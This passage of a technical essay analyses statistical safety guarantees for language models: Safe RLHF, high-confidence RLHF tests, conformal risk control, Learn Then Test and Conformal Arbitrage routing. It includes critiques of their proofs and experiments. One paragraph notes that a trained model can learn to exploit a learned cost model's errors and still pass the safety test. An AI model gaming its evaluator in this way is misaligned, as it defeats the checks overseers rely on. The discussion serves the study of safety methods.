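Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, from 2023, was the first method to bring this kind of constraint into RLHF. Its separate reward and cost models supply the two scores. The multiplier follows a variant of the usual update:

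ln μ ← ln μ + η × μ × (average cost − α).

Updating the logarithm of μ keeps μ positive. With μ = 1, η = 0.01 and an average cost 2 above the limit, μ rises to 1.02. The extra factor of μ in the update makes changes smaller when μ is small. At μ = 0.1, the same excess cost raises μ by only about a hundredth as much. A multiplier that has fallen while the model was safe will therefore rise slowly if the model becomes unsafe again.

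The researchers started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and trained it in three rounds, each with fresh replies and annotations. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that made it give harmful replies. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer its replies to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

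These gains come from the new data and the attacks as well as the constraint. To isolate the effect of the moving multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared it with training on reward − ν × cost for seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against the original. The two lowest values and the three highest each improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF on both objectives.

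This is weaker evidence for a moving weight than it looks. If a matching fixed weight exists, it is probably close to where the multiplier settled, and Safe RLHF did not test that value. With the moving weight, the paper also divides the combined signal by 1 + μ, which keeps the drift penalty's share steady however large μ becomes, but its formula for the fixed weights has no such division. If the fixed-weight runs used that formula as written, a weight of 100 would have far outweighed the drift penalty as well as the reward, and the model would have performed worse for reasons unrelated to the weight being fixed.

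They also changed the limit itself, from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two. The multiplier's starting value went from 1 to 0.5 and back to 1, and its step size rose from 0.01 to 0.04. They may have had good reasons, but a limit that changes between rounds along with the step size is hard to distinguish from a tuned hyperparameter.

Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. The multiplier responds to a moving average of cost scores from recent batches, which can fall below the limit by chance, and the method includes no safety margin to account for the sample size. The scores also come from prompts on which the model is being trained, so they may understate its cost on new prompts. Training can also stop while the model is over the limit. A developer could measure the average cost on new prompts afterwards, but the method has no rule for how far below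 the limit that average should be, or for what to do if it is too high.

In theory, constrained training can come with guarantees of this kind. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a finite-sample analysis of constrained learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Testing the model after training is more practical.

### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds such a test to Safe RLHF. The developer chooses a limit α and a tolerated failure probability δ, then splits the prompts into a large training set and a smaller held-out set.

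Training produces one candidate model. It uses a multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but with a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ α.

The pessimistic margin is needed because training compares a huge number of slightly different models on the same data, and the one that looks safest usually does so partly by chance. Without the margin, the candidate would tend to do worse on new prompts and fail the test.

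The candidate then answers the m prompts in the held-out set, and the cost model scores the replies. From the average score c̄ and the standard deviation s, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the true expected cost,

U = c̄ + t × s / √m,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If U is at or below α, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer has to get more data, relax the limit or keep an older model. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero without subtracting the limit, which is right only when the limit is zero.)

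The paper uses 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, which gives t = 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 1.28 × 5 / √4,000, or about 0.10. With a limit of 0, a candidate with an average cost of −0.20 passes because U is −0.10. A candidate with an average cost of −0.05 fails because U is 0.05, even though its average is within the limit. With 100 held-out prompts, the margin would be about 0.65 and both would fail.

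The guarantee holds because an unsafe candidate can pass the test only if U is below the candidate's true expected cost, and U is built so that this happens with probability at most δ. This proof relies only on the test, so it applies however the candidate was trained. Training with the pessimistic constraint makes a candidate more likely to pass.

The t-based bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation with thousands of prompts unless a few replies have enormous costs. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the scores, from a to b:

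U = c̄ + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

If scores could run from −20 to 20, the margin in the example would be about 0.68 instead of 0.10. This weaker assumption makes the test much stricter.

### Results of the high-confidence method

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the Peking University group that made PKU-SafeRLHF.

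To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. All 30 candidates passed the test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would show no failures only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee comfortably. However, the runs were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. Since every candidate was safe, the experiment also did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

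A second experiment trained Llama 3.2-3B once per method at each of five limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the test.

| Limit on expected cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| High-confidence RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

The likely reason is the size of the margin used in training. The formula for K is

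K = 4 × t / √B + 2 × t / √m,

where B is the batch size, each t matches its own sample size, and the factors 4 and 2 are values that worked well in practice. With the published settings, K comes to roughly one standard deviation if B counts the 32 replies on one processor, or half of one if it counts all 128 on four. The test itself needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The method was therefore aiming far below the stated limit, and Safe RLHF might have met the same limits if someone had simply given it stricter ones.

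GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' replies to 100 test prompts. It rated the high-confidence Llama model more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 57 to 29 for helpfulness and 49 to 33 for harmlessness. It is odd that a stricter safety constraint would make a model more helpful, and the paper doesn't explain why. The harmlessness leads are modest for a sample this small, since chance would produce a gap like 49 to 33 about one time in ten.

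### What the test certifies

The test certifies the expected cost, as scored by a learned cost model, for prompts like the held-out ones. People's judgments of harm may differ from those scores. Because training and testing use the same cost model, a candidate that has learned to exploit the model's errors will pass on new prompts too. Such errors are not rare, since Dai and colleagues' unified cost model matched crowdworkers' safe and unsafe labels only 86% of the time.

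The limit itself is also questionable, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had used to fix the zero point. Adding 3 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could turn a pass into "No Solution Found". In their plots, Chittepu and colleagues count replies with a cost above zero as harmful, though nothing in the training puts the boundary there. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the limit as a margin of improvement over the original model. Any constant added to all the scores then cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

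A limit on the average cost also lets very safe replies offset unsafe ones. For example, three replies with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 12 average 0. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. When they trained a model with Safe RLHF, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe towards the end of training. They fix this by counting negative costs as zero before averaging. The four replies then average 3, and the average is 0 only if every reply is safe. In their experiment, this left only a few unsafe replies per batch.

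*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who developed the high-confidence method, addresses the same weakness by comparing the new model's whole range of costs with the original model's. The resulting models were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's and more harmless, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The constraint is looser than its description suggests, because it adds up the improvements where the new model's costs are lower and ignores the places where they are higher. A model could therefore meet the constraint even if its worst replies became more harmful, as long as its ordinary replies improved enough.

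The 90% confidence level describes the testing procedure, so a model that passes does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being safe. If every candidate that training produced were slightly unsafe, the test would still pass up to one in ten, and every model it passed would be unsafe. A developer who retrained after every failure, with new test prompts each time, could have up to a 65% chance of passing an unsafe model within ten tries. Learn Then Test, a method for choosing among many candidate settings, corrects for the added risk from repeated attempts.

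### Seldonian algorithms

The data split, the safety test and the option to return no solution come from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017). The paper calls an algorithm Seldonian if its probability of returning a solution that breaks the user's limit is at most δ. The user defines the unwanted behaviour, and the algorithm's designer has to make the guarantee hold. In one example, which predicted the grades of 43,303 students, standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In another example, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. In 200 trials it never chose a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common,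 while a standard algorithm often did. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) uses a similar test to check whether a policy trained on human preferences is an improvement.

In the insulin example, the limit was relative to the patient's existing treatment, so keeping that treatment met the limit automatically when the algorithm found nothing better. High-confidence RLHF uses an absolute limit and counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. That is reasonable if the developer then releases nothing. But if the developer falls back on the original model, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and it may be less safe than the model that was rejected.

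A new limit still usually requires a new training run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids this by balancing reward against cost while the model generates a reply.

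## How calibration data limits the risk of a threshold

Calibration adjusts a threshold after training. It needs a safety margin because a threshold can look safe on a few hundred examples by luck. Conformal risk control (CRC) and Learn Then Test (LTT) set that margin differently and give different guarantees.

### The CRC rule

CRC, which dates from 2022, requires that the loss have a known maximum, B, and that it never rise on any single case as λ rises. A larger λ therefore has to mean more caution. In the earlier chatbot example, a higher λ let more replies through, because the filter withheld replies with an unsafety score above λ. To match the usual statement of CRC, suppose from now on that the filter withholds any reply with a score above 1 − λ. Raising λ can then only reduce violations, as the second condition requires.

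If the n calibration cases have an average loss of R̂(λ) at a given threshold, CRC picks the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the total calibration loss plus B, divided by n + 1. This is the average loss after adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and the developer checks that it is within budget. Overman and Bayati use this rule in Conformal Arbitrage, with B set to 1.

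The company in the earlier example had 200 checked requests and a budget of 5%. At λ = 0.2 the filter sent 15 violations, and (15 + 1) / 201 is 8.0%, which is too high. At λ = 0.4 it sent 8, and (8 + 1) / 201 is 4.5%, so the company would choose 0.4. The imaginary case matters only near the limit. Ten violations in 200 requests are exactly 5%, but adding the imaginary case raises the rate to 5.5%, so CRC allows at most nine.

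The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case, at the threshold CRC picks, is at most α.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the chosen threshold, λ̂, with an ideal threshold that nobody can compute. The calibration cases are numbered 1 to n, and the next case is n + 1.

1. Suppose somebody could already see the loss on the next case. They would take all n + 1 cases and find the smallest λ at which the average loss is at most α. Call this ideal threshold λ*.
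2. λ* depends on the n + 1 cases as a group and not on their order. Exchangeability means that, given the group, each case is equally likely to be the one that came last. The expected loss of the last case at λ* is therefore the average of all n + 1 losses at λ*, which is at most α.
3. λ̂ is at least as large as λ*. The next case's loss can't exceed B, so at λ̂ the average over all n + 1 cases is at most (calibration total + B) / (n + 1), which the rule keeps at or below α. λ̂ therefore meets the condition that defines λ*, and λ* is the smallest threshold that does.
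4. No case's loss rises with λ, so the next case's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ*. Its expected value is therefore at most α.

The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model or the unsafety score is, but with a useless score the filter has to withhold far more replies to stay within the risk budget.

The proof needs λ* because exchangeability doesn't apply to λ̂ directly. The developer fitted λ̂ to the first n cases and not to the next one, so the expected loss on the next case at λ̂ doesn't equal the expected average over all n + 1 cases. *CORA* (2026), which uses CRC to limit harmful actions by agents that operate mobile phones, gives a short proof that skips λ* and equates these two quantities. Its conclusion is still correct for losses that move in one direction with the threshold.

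Only step 4 uses monotonicity, but the guarantee can fail without it. Suppose a developer has 100 settings, each of which fails on a random 20% of cases, independently of the others, and a last setting that withholds everything and never fails. With 50 calibration cases and a 10% budget, CRC accepts a setting with four errors or fewer. Each of the 100 has only a 1.9% chance of making so few errors, but the chance that at least one does is about 85%. When that happens, CRC picks a setting that will fail on 20% of future cases, so the expected loss is about 17%. Steps 1 to 3 hold in this example, but step 4 fails because a later setting in the list isn't necessarily safer. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replace monotonicity with conditions on how stable the calibration procedure is.

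### How many errors CRC allows

When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a count:

errors + 1 ≤ α × (n + 1).

Conformal risk control (CRC) adds one imaginary error to the calibration cases and requires the resulting average to stay within the budget. With a budget of 10% and 500 cases, it allows at most 49 errors, because 50/501 is just under 10%. With nine cases it allows none, because the imaginary error alone brings the average to 10%. With eight cases, that error makes the average 1/9, or about 11%, so the calibration data can't certify any threshold, even one with no observed errors. The developer then has to fall back on a setting that is safe by design, such as withholding every reply.

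A larger maximum loss requires more data. If the company scores violations by severity from 0 to 3, the maximum loss B is 3, and a budget of 0.10 requires at least 29 cases. With 500 cases, the severity scores can add up to at most 47.

Ranking the cases gives a more direct explanation of why the rule works for 0/1 losses. Each case has a lowest λ that prevents its violation. If no two cases share the same value, allowing 49 errors in 500 calibration cases means setting λ to the 50th highest of their values. The next case violates the policy if its value is higher than this λ, which puts it among the top 50 of all 501 cases. It is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a violation is 50/501, or 9.98%. The violation rate among the calibration cases is only 49/500, or 9.8%, and the shortcut proof does not account for this difference.

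CRC uses almost the whole budget in this case, but it can leave more unused when samples are small and losses take many values. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) tested CRC on image classification, where the system could reply with a broad category when it was unsure. With 50 calibration cases and a 15% budget, CRC's average risk was 14.21%. The paper's method calculates how much budget CRC would leave unused on each possible set of n + 1 cases and redistributes it among them. Repeating this raised the average risk to 14.95% and cut the average number of labels in a prediction from 10.77 to 8.92. The resulting threshold is no more cautious than CRC's for any calibration sample, and the guarantee stays the same.

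### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (LTT; Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) limits the chance of choosing an unsafe setting, meaning one whose true risk is above α. The developer lists the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that it is unsafe. The calibration data then give a p-value, which is small when the setting made fewer errors than an unsafe setting would be likely to make. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of u or less is at most u, for any u. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the setting.

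The candidates don't have to be values of one threshold, and their losses don't have to fall as λ rises. This allows some natural measures of risk that CRC can't handle directly, such as the error rate among the answers a system chooses to send. If it sends ten answers and one is wrong, the error rate is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five of the correct answers raises the error rate to 20%.

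Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, derive a simple p-value from Hoeffding's inequality for losses between 0 and 1:

p = exp(−2n × (α − R̂)²) if R̂ is below α, and p = 1 otherwise.

Suppose the developer fixes one setting in advance and accepts a 10% chance of certifying it wrongly (δ = 0.10). With 500 cases and a risk budget of 10%, 26 errors give an error rate of 5.2% and a p-value of exp(−2.304), or 0.0999, just below δ. With 27 errors the p-value is 0.12, so the setting fails. The limit is therefore 26 errors, about half of what CRC allows.

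Most of that caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1. When each output is simply right or wrong, the developer can instead calculate the exact binomial probability that a setting with a true error rate of 10% would make as few errors as observed, which allows 40 errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 and allows 37.

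### Testing many settings

Developers usually test more than one setting, and each extra test adds to the chance of certifying an unsafe one, as each retraining attempt did in high-confidence RLHF. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings. This keeps the total chance of certifying an unsafe setting to at most δ, even when the tests are dependent, as they are when they use the same cases. Each test becomes much stricter when there are many settings. With 100 settings and δ = 0.10, each test needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, and Hoeffding's bound allows only eight errors in 500 cases.

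Fixed-order testing avoids this penalty. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer puts the settings in order, usually from most to least cautious. They then test each setting at the full δ and stop at the first that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many unsafe settings follow. Any order chosen without using the calibration data is valid, but a bad order can end the search before it reaches the useful settings.

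The table compares how many errors each rule allows in 500 calibration cases, with a risk budget of 10% and, for LTT, δ = 0.10.

| Rule | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| Calibration average of at most 10%, no margin | 50 |
| CRC | 49 |
| LTT, exact binomial, one setting or fixed order | 40 |
| LTT, Hoeffding–Bentkus, one setting or fixed order | 37 |
| LTT, Hoeffding, one setting or fixed order | 26 |
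| LTT, Hoeffding, Bonferroni over 100 settings | 8 |

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies an assistant that reuses a stored response when it is confident of what the user wants and otherwise calls a language model. The error to limit is reusing the wrong response. On one set of requests, with the limit set at 10%, fixed-order testing let the assistant reuse stored responses for 94.0% of requests, compared with 73.8% when δ was split among the thresholds.

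After testing, the developer can deploy any certified setting and can use the same calibration data to pick the most helpful one. The guarantee still holds because δ bounds the probability that the certified set contains any setting whose risk exceeds the limit. If no setting passes, LTT returns an empty set.

A two-dimensional grid of settings has no obvious order for testing, but the developer can learn one from separate data. Pareto Testing, a method for controlling several risks at once, uses the same idea. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses both CRC and LTT. CRC sets the threshold for hallucinations because it is a single number. Omissions depend on two numbers, so the system chooses them with LTT, testing the settings in a fixed order.

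*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates language models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The procedure tests up to 200 thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first failure. Kotte calls this conformal risk control, but it is fixed-order testing and gives the same form of guarantee as LTT.

### Expected risk and high-probability risk

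CRC gives a marginal guarantee. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the next case. If a thousand companies each drew their own 500 calibration cases and set a threshold with CRC, their violation rates would average at most 10%. But any one company's threshold may have a violation rate above 10%.

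For 0/1 losses without ties, *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the exact distribution of a company's true violation rate. With 500 calibration cases and a 10% budget, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 451, which has a mean of 9.98% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. About 48% of the companies would be over budget, but most only slightly, since nine in ten would have a rate between roughly 8% and 12%.

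Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often this happens. In a simulation with only ten calibration cases and a 40% risk limit, the average risk under CRC was 33.6%, but 20.92% of 10,000 trials went over the limit. They also tested CRC on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs whose objects the system had to list. With 1,000 calibration images, 43.76% of trials exceeded the limit on missed objects.

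The method of *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), a forerunner of LTT, requires a risk that never rises as λ increases. In a comparison with CRC, this method, using Hoeffding's bound, kept the risk within the limit in all 10,000 trials, but it listed an average of 3.57 objects per image, against 2.93 for CRC.

Snell and Griffiths' method falls in between. CRC gives each calibration loss, and the imaginary worst case, the same weight of 1/(n + 1). Snell and Griffiths instead draw many sets of random weights that average 1/(n + 1), and choose the smallest λ for which the weighted loss is within the limit in 95% of the draws. On MS-COCO, their method exceeded the limit in 5.11% of trials, close to the 5% target, and listed 3.04 objects per image.

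These trials test LTT's guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the true risk of the chosen setting is at most α. The Beta distribution shows how cautious each version is. Allowing 40 errors in 500 leaves a 7.5% chance that the true violation rate is over 10%, close to the permitted 10% chance. Allowing 26 reduces that chance to less than 1 in 10,000, but the filter's expected violation rate is then 5.4%, so it withholds many replies that a 10% limit would have let through.

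LTT doesn't limit how bad an unlucky result can be. With δ = 0.10, its guarantee would still hold if one calibration sample in ten produced a setting that always failed, which would make the expected risk as high as 19%. This is unlikely with a sensible list of settings and hundreds of cases, but because it is possible, LTT's guarantee doesn't imply CRC's at the same α. LTT also needs calibration cases that are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Neither guarantee covers a change in traffic after calibration.

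LTT's guarantee is a better fit for a company that calibrates once and then runs the filter for a year, because the company depends on a single draw of the calibration data. CRC suits a company that recalibrates every week on fresh cases and cares about its total number of violations, because good and bad weeks average out.

### How much calibration data is enough

Below a certain sample size, no threshold can pass, even with zero errors. The table gives the smallest number of cases at which a threshold with zero errors passes, using δ = 0.10 for the two versions of LTT.

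| Risk budget | CRC | LTT, exact binomial | LTT, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 116 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 11,513 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 1,151,293 |

Hoeffding's bound is a poor choice for small budgets because it ignores how little the losses vary when errors are rare.

A useful filter needs more data than these minimums. For CRC, extra data barely changes the expected violation rate but narrows the spread around it. With a 10% budget, the standard deviation of the true rate is about 4 percentage points with 50 cases, 1.3 with 500 and 0.4 with 5,000. For LTT, extra data reduces the unused budget. Hoeffding's bound allows an error rate of up to 5.2% in 500 cases and 8.5% in 5,000.

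*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* gives a rule of thumb, based on simulations, for how many calibration cases are enough to bring the upper bound on the risk within 10% of the true risk. It took about 1,000 cases for a risk budget of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. Limiting severe violations to one per thousand replies therefore requires thousands of checked examples, however good the filter is. The cost of labelling may limit how low a company can set its risk budget.

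### Trying several scores or budgets

Both guarantees assume that the developer fixed the score and the budget before looking at the calibration data. Suppose a developer has ten equally good unsafety scores, calibrates a filter with each one using CRC and the same 500 cases, and keeps the filter that withholds the fewest replies. Each filter has an expected violation rate of 9.98%, but the developer has kept the one whose violations the calibration cases happened to understate the most. If the ten calibration errors were independent, that filter's expected violation rate would be about 12%. Prinster and colleagues describe the same bias in choosing the most aggressive policy that still looks safe.

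With LTT, the developer can correct for this by treating every combination of score and threshold as a candidate. For example, they can run a separate fixed-order test for each of the ten scores at δ = 0.01 instead of 0.10. By the exact binomial calculation, a threshold then passes with at most 34 errors in 500 instead of 40, and the developer may keep whichever certified filter works best.

CRC has no δ to divide, so the simplest remedy is to calibrate on fresh data. The developer can compare scores on half of the cases and calibrate the best one on the other half. With 250 cases left, CRC allows 24 errors and the expected violation rate is just under 10%, although the actual rate varies more. Kotte proves that LTT's guarantee likewise holds for a combination of several scores if the developer learns the combination on data separate from the calibration set.

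Choosing the budget α needs the same care. A company might run CRC at 3%, 5% and 8%, compare how many replies each threshold withholds, and choose 5% because it withholds so few. The calibration data have then helped to choose α, and the number withheld at 5% may have been low because of a lucky sample. The company can explore budgets on one set of cases, but it should calculate the final threshold on another.

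## How Conformal Arbitrage chooses between two models

Conformal Arbitrage, which Overman and Bayati presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses the CRC rule to choose between two models. If the Primary, which serves the main objective, scores one option above the others by a large enough margin, the system picks that option. Otherwise, the Guardian, which protects the other objective, chooses among the Primary's top-scoring options. Calibration sets this margin.

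### The candidate set and the loss

For each request, the method needs a finite list of actions, such as the four answers to a multiple-choice question or two drafted replies. The Primary gives each action a a score p(a), and the Guardian gives it a score g(a). Higher is better for both. The candidate set contains the actions that the Primary scores within λ of its favourite:

C(λ) = all actions a with p(a) ≥ (highest p) − λ.

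The loss is the best Guardian score in the full list minus the best Guardian score in the candidate set:

L(λ) = highest g in the full list − highest g in C(λ).

Suppose there are three actions. The Primary scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the Guardian scores them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

| λ | Candidates | Best Guardian score among them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
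| 0.25 | First, second | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 0.75 | All three | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The second action joins the set at λ = 0.2 and the third at λ = 0.7, so the loss changes only at those two points. Raising λ can add actions to the set but never removes any, so the loss never increases with λ, as CRC requires. If the Primary's scores lie between 0 and 1, the set at λ = 1 always includes every action, and the loss is zero.

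### Calibration and deployment

To calibrate, the developer has both models score every action for n past requests. If the Guardian's scores also lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 1, and CRC picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss at λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 requests and a risk budget of 0.10, the total loss can be at most 9. In this table of invented results, λ = 0.3 is the smallest value that qualifies.

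| λ | Total loss, 99 requests | (Total + 1) / 100 | Requests sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.0 | 0.250 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 14.5 | 0.155 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.096 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.062 | 57% |

The system then handles each new request in three steps.

1. The Primary scores all the actions, and the system forms the candidate set with the calibrated λ.
2. If the set has one member, the system delivers it without calling the Guardian.
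3. Otherwise the Guardian scores the candidates, and the system delivers the one with the highest Guardian score.

At λ = 0.3, the request with Primary scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 has two candidates, the first and second actions. The Guardian scores the second higher, so the user gets that one. The Guardian scores the third action slightly higher still, but its Primary score is too low for it to be a candidate.

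The set has one member exactly when the Primary's two highest scores differ by more than λ. Overman and Bayati call any rule of this kind a score-gap router. Under their formal definition, the Primary acts when the gap equals λ, but their algorithm defers. The difference matters when scores are round numbers. In the three-action example with λ = 0.2, the algorithm defers and the loss is 0.1, but under the definition the Primary would act and the loss would be 0.6. The risk guarantee applies to the algorithm's version because the developer calibrated that version's loss.

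If there are too few calibration cases for any λ to pass, the system uses the largest λ, and the Guardian always chooses from the full list.

### A guarantee relative to the Guardian

The loss has a simple meaning. If the candidate set has one member, the system delivers it, so it is trivially the Guardian's best candidate. If the set has several, the Guardian picks its best. Either way,

L(λ) = highest g in the full list − g(delivered action).

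CRC therefore guarantees that the delivered action scores, on average, at most α below the Guardian's top-scoring action. This guarantee is relative to the Guardian's scores, which can be wrong. Suppose a question targets a popular misconception, and the Guardian scores the false answer 0.9 and the true one 0.3. Delivering the false answer then has a loss of 0, while the true one has a loss of 0.6. A small α would keep the system close to the Guardian's mistakes.

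An answer key can partly fix this. Before calibrating for the TruthfulQA experiment, Overman and Bayati changed the Guardian's scores so that its top answer got 1 if it was correct and everything else got 0. The loss is then 1 if the Guardian was right and the candidate set left out the right answer, and 0 otherwise. On average, the system's accuracy can therefore fall at most α below the Guardian's. If the Guardian is GPT-4.1, which answers 83.3% of the questions correctly, and the budget α is 10%, expected accuracy is at least 73.3%. The developer needs the key only for calibration.

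For this to work, the Guardian must rank the candidates the same way whether it is given the full list or only the candidates. The TruthfulQA prompt shows the model all the answers together, and a model might score two answers differently once the other two are removed. Overman and Bayati estimated the price of a shortened Guardian prompt by scaling down the price of the full one, which suggests that their Guardian scored full lists. A developer who shortens the list should check that the choices stay the same.

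Overman and Bayati also describe a variant in which the Guardian, once called, chooses from the full list. In the three-action example at λ = 0.25, the user would get the third action instead of the second, which would lower the loss from 0.1 to 0 but also lower the Primary score from 0.7 to 0.2. The risk bound still holds, because the change never increases the loss on any request. They keep the restricted version as the default because of the drop in Primary score and because sending a long list to an expensive Guardian would use up much of the savings.

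A developer who prefers the variant could also calibrate it on its own loss, which is zero whenever the Guardian is called. This loss never exceeds the original loss and still never increases with λ, so CRC would often choose a smaller λ and call the Guardian less often.

### The utility theorem

A system that called the Guardian every time would stay within any budget, so the developer also wants to know how much of the main objective calibration gives up. Overman and Bayati address this with a theorem. Let R(λ) be the expected loss at a given threshold and U(λ) the expected utility, meaning whatever the Primary is there to provide. The theorem makes these assumptions:

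- The calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability.
- Loss and utility both have limited ranges, and neither rises with λ on any case.
- R is continuous and strictly decreasing.
- U is Lipschitz, which means that changing λ by some amount d changes U by at most a fixed multiple of d.

Let λ* be the smallest threshold with R(λ*) ≤ α, the one a developer with unlimited data would pick. Since utility never rises with λ, λ* has the highest utility of all thresholds within the budget. By the theorem, the calibrated threshold λ̂ falls short of this utility by at most a constant divided by n, on average. Ten times as much calibration data would cut this O(1/n) bound to about a tenth.

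The assumption that utility never rises as λ grows holds if the Primary's own scores measure utility. A larger λ adds only actions with lower Primary scores than the existing candidates, so the Guardian's choice can only move down the Primary's ranking. In the three-action example, the Primary score of the delivered action falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.2. If people judge helpfulness instead, they may well find the second action more helpful than the first.

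The theorem compares only thresholds on the Primary's score gap, so it doesn't show whether a router that uses other information would work better. For example, in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) train a logistic regression on text embeddings (numerical representations of the text) to decide whether a query can go to the cheaper model.

The proof never uses the score gap, so it would also apply to a router that drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each request and called the Guardian whenever the number was at most λ. The theorem is therefore about how well CRC finds a good threshold within a family of rules, and it gives no reason to prefer rules based on the score gap.

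### Two gaps in the proof

The proof starts from a result by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. If the losses are independent draws, and no particular λ has a positive probability of being a point where the loss jumps, then the average risk under CRC is at least

α − 2B / (n + 1),

where B is the maximum loss. CRC therefore uses nearly the whole budget on average over calibration samples. Overman and Bayati's proof turns this into a claim about every sample: that R(λ̂) always lies between R(λ*) − 2B/(n + 1) and R(λ*).

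That does not follow, and it is false. If it were true, then with 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% budget and B = 1, the true risk would always fall between 9.8% and 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran CRC with those settings on a system that outlines polyps in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 9.87%, as the theory predicts, but its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images. For 0/1 losses, though, the exact Beta distribution confirms that the claim is false, since it puts the true risk over budget for nearly half of all calibration samples.

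The second gap concerns the step from risk to threshold. The proof argues that because R is continuous and strictly decreasing, a small error in risk means a proportionally small error in λ. But a strictly decreasing curve can be momentarily flat. For example,

R(λ) = 0.5 − 4 × (λ − 0.5)³

falls from 1 to 0 as λ goes from 0 to 1 and has zero slope at λ = 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, an error of 0.001 in the risk moves the threshold by 0.063. The proof needs the extra assumption that the slope of R stays away from zero.

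### What an O(1/n) rate would require

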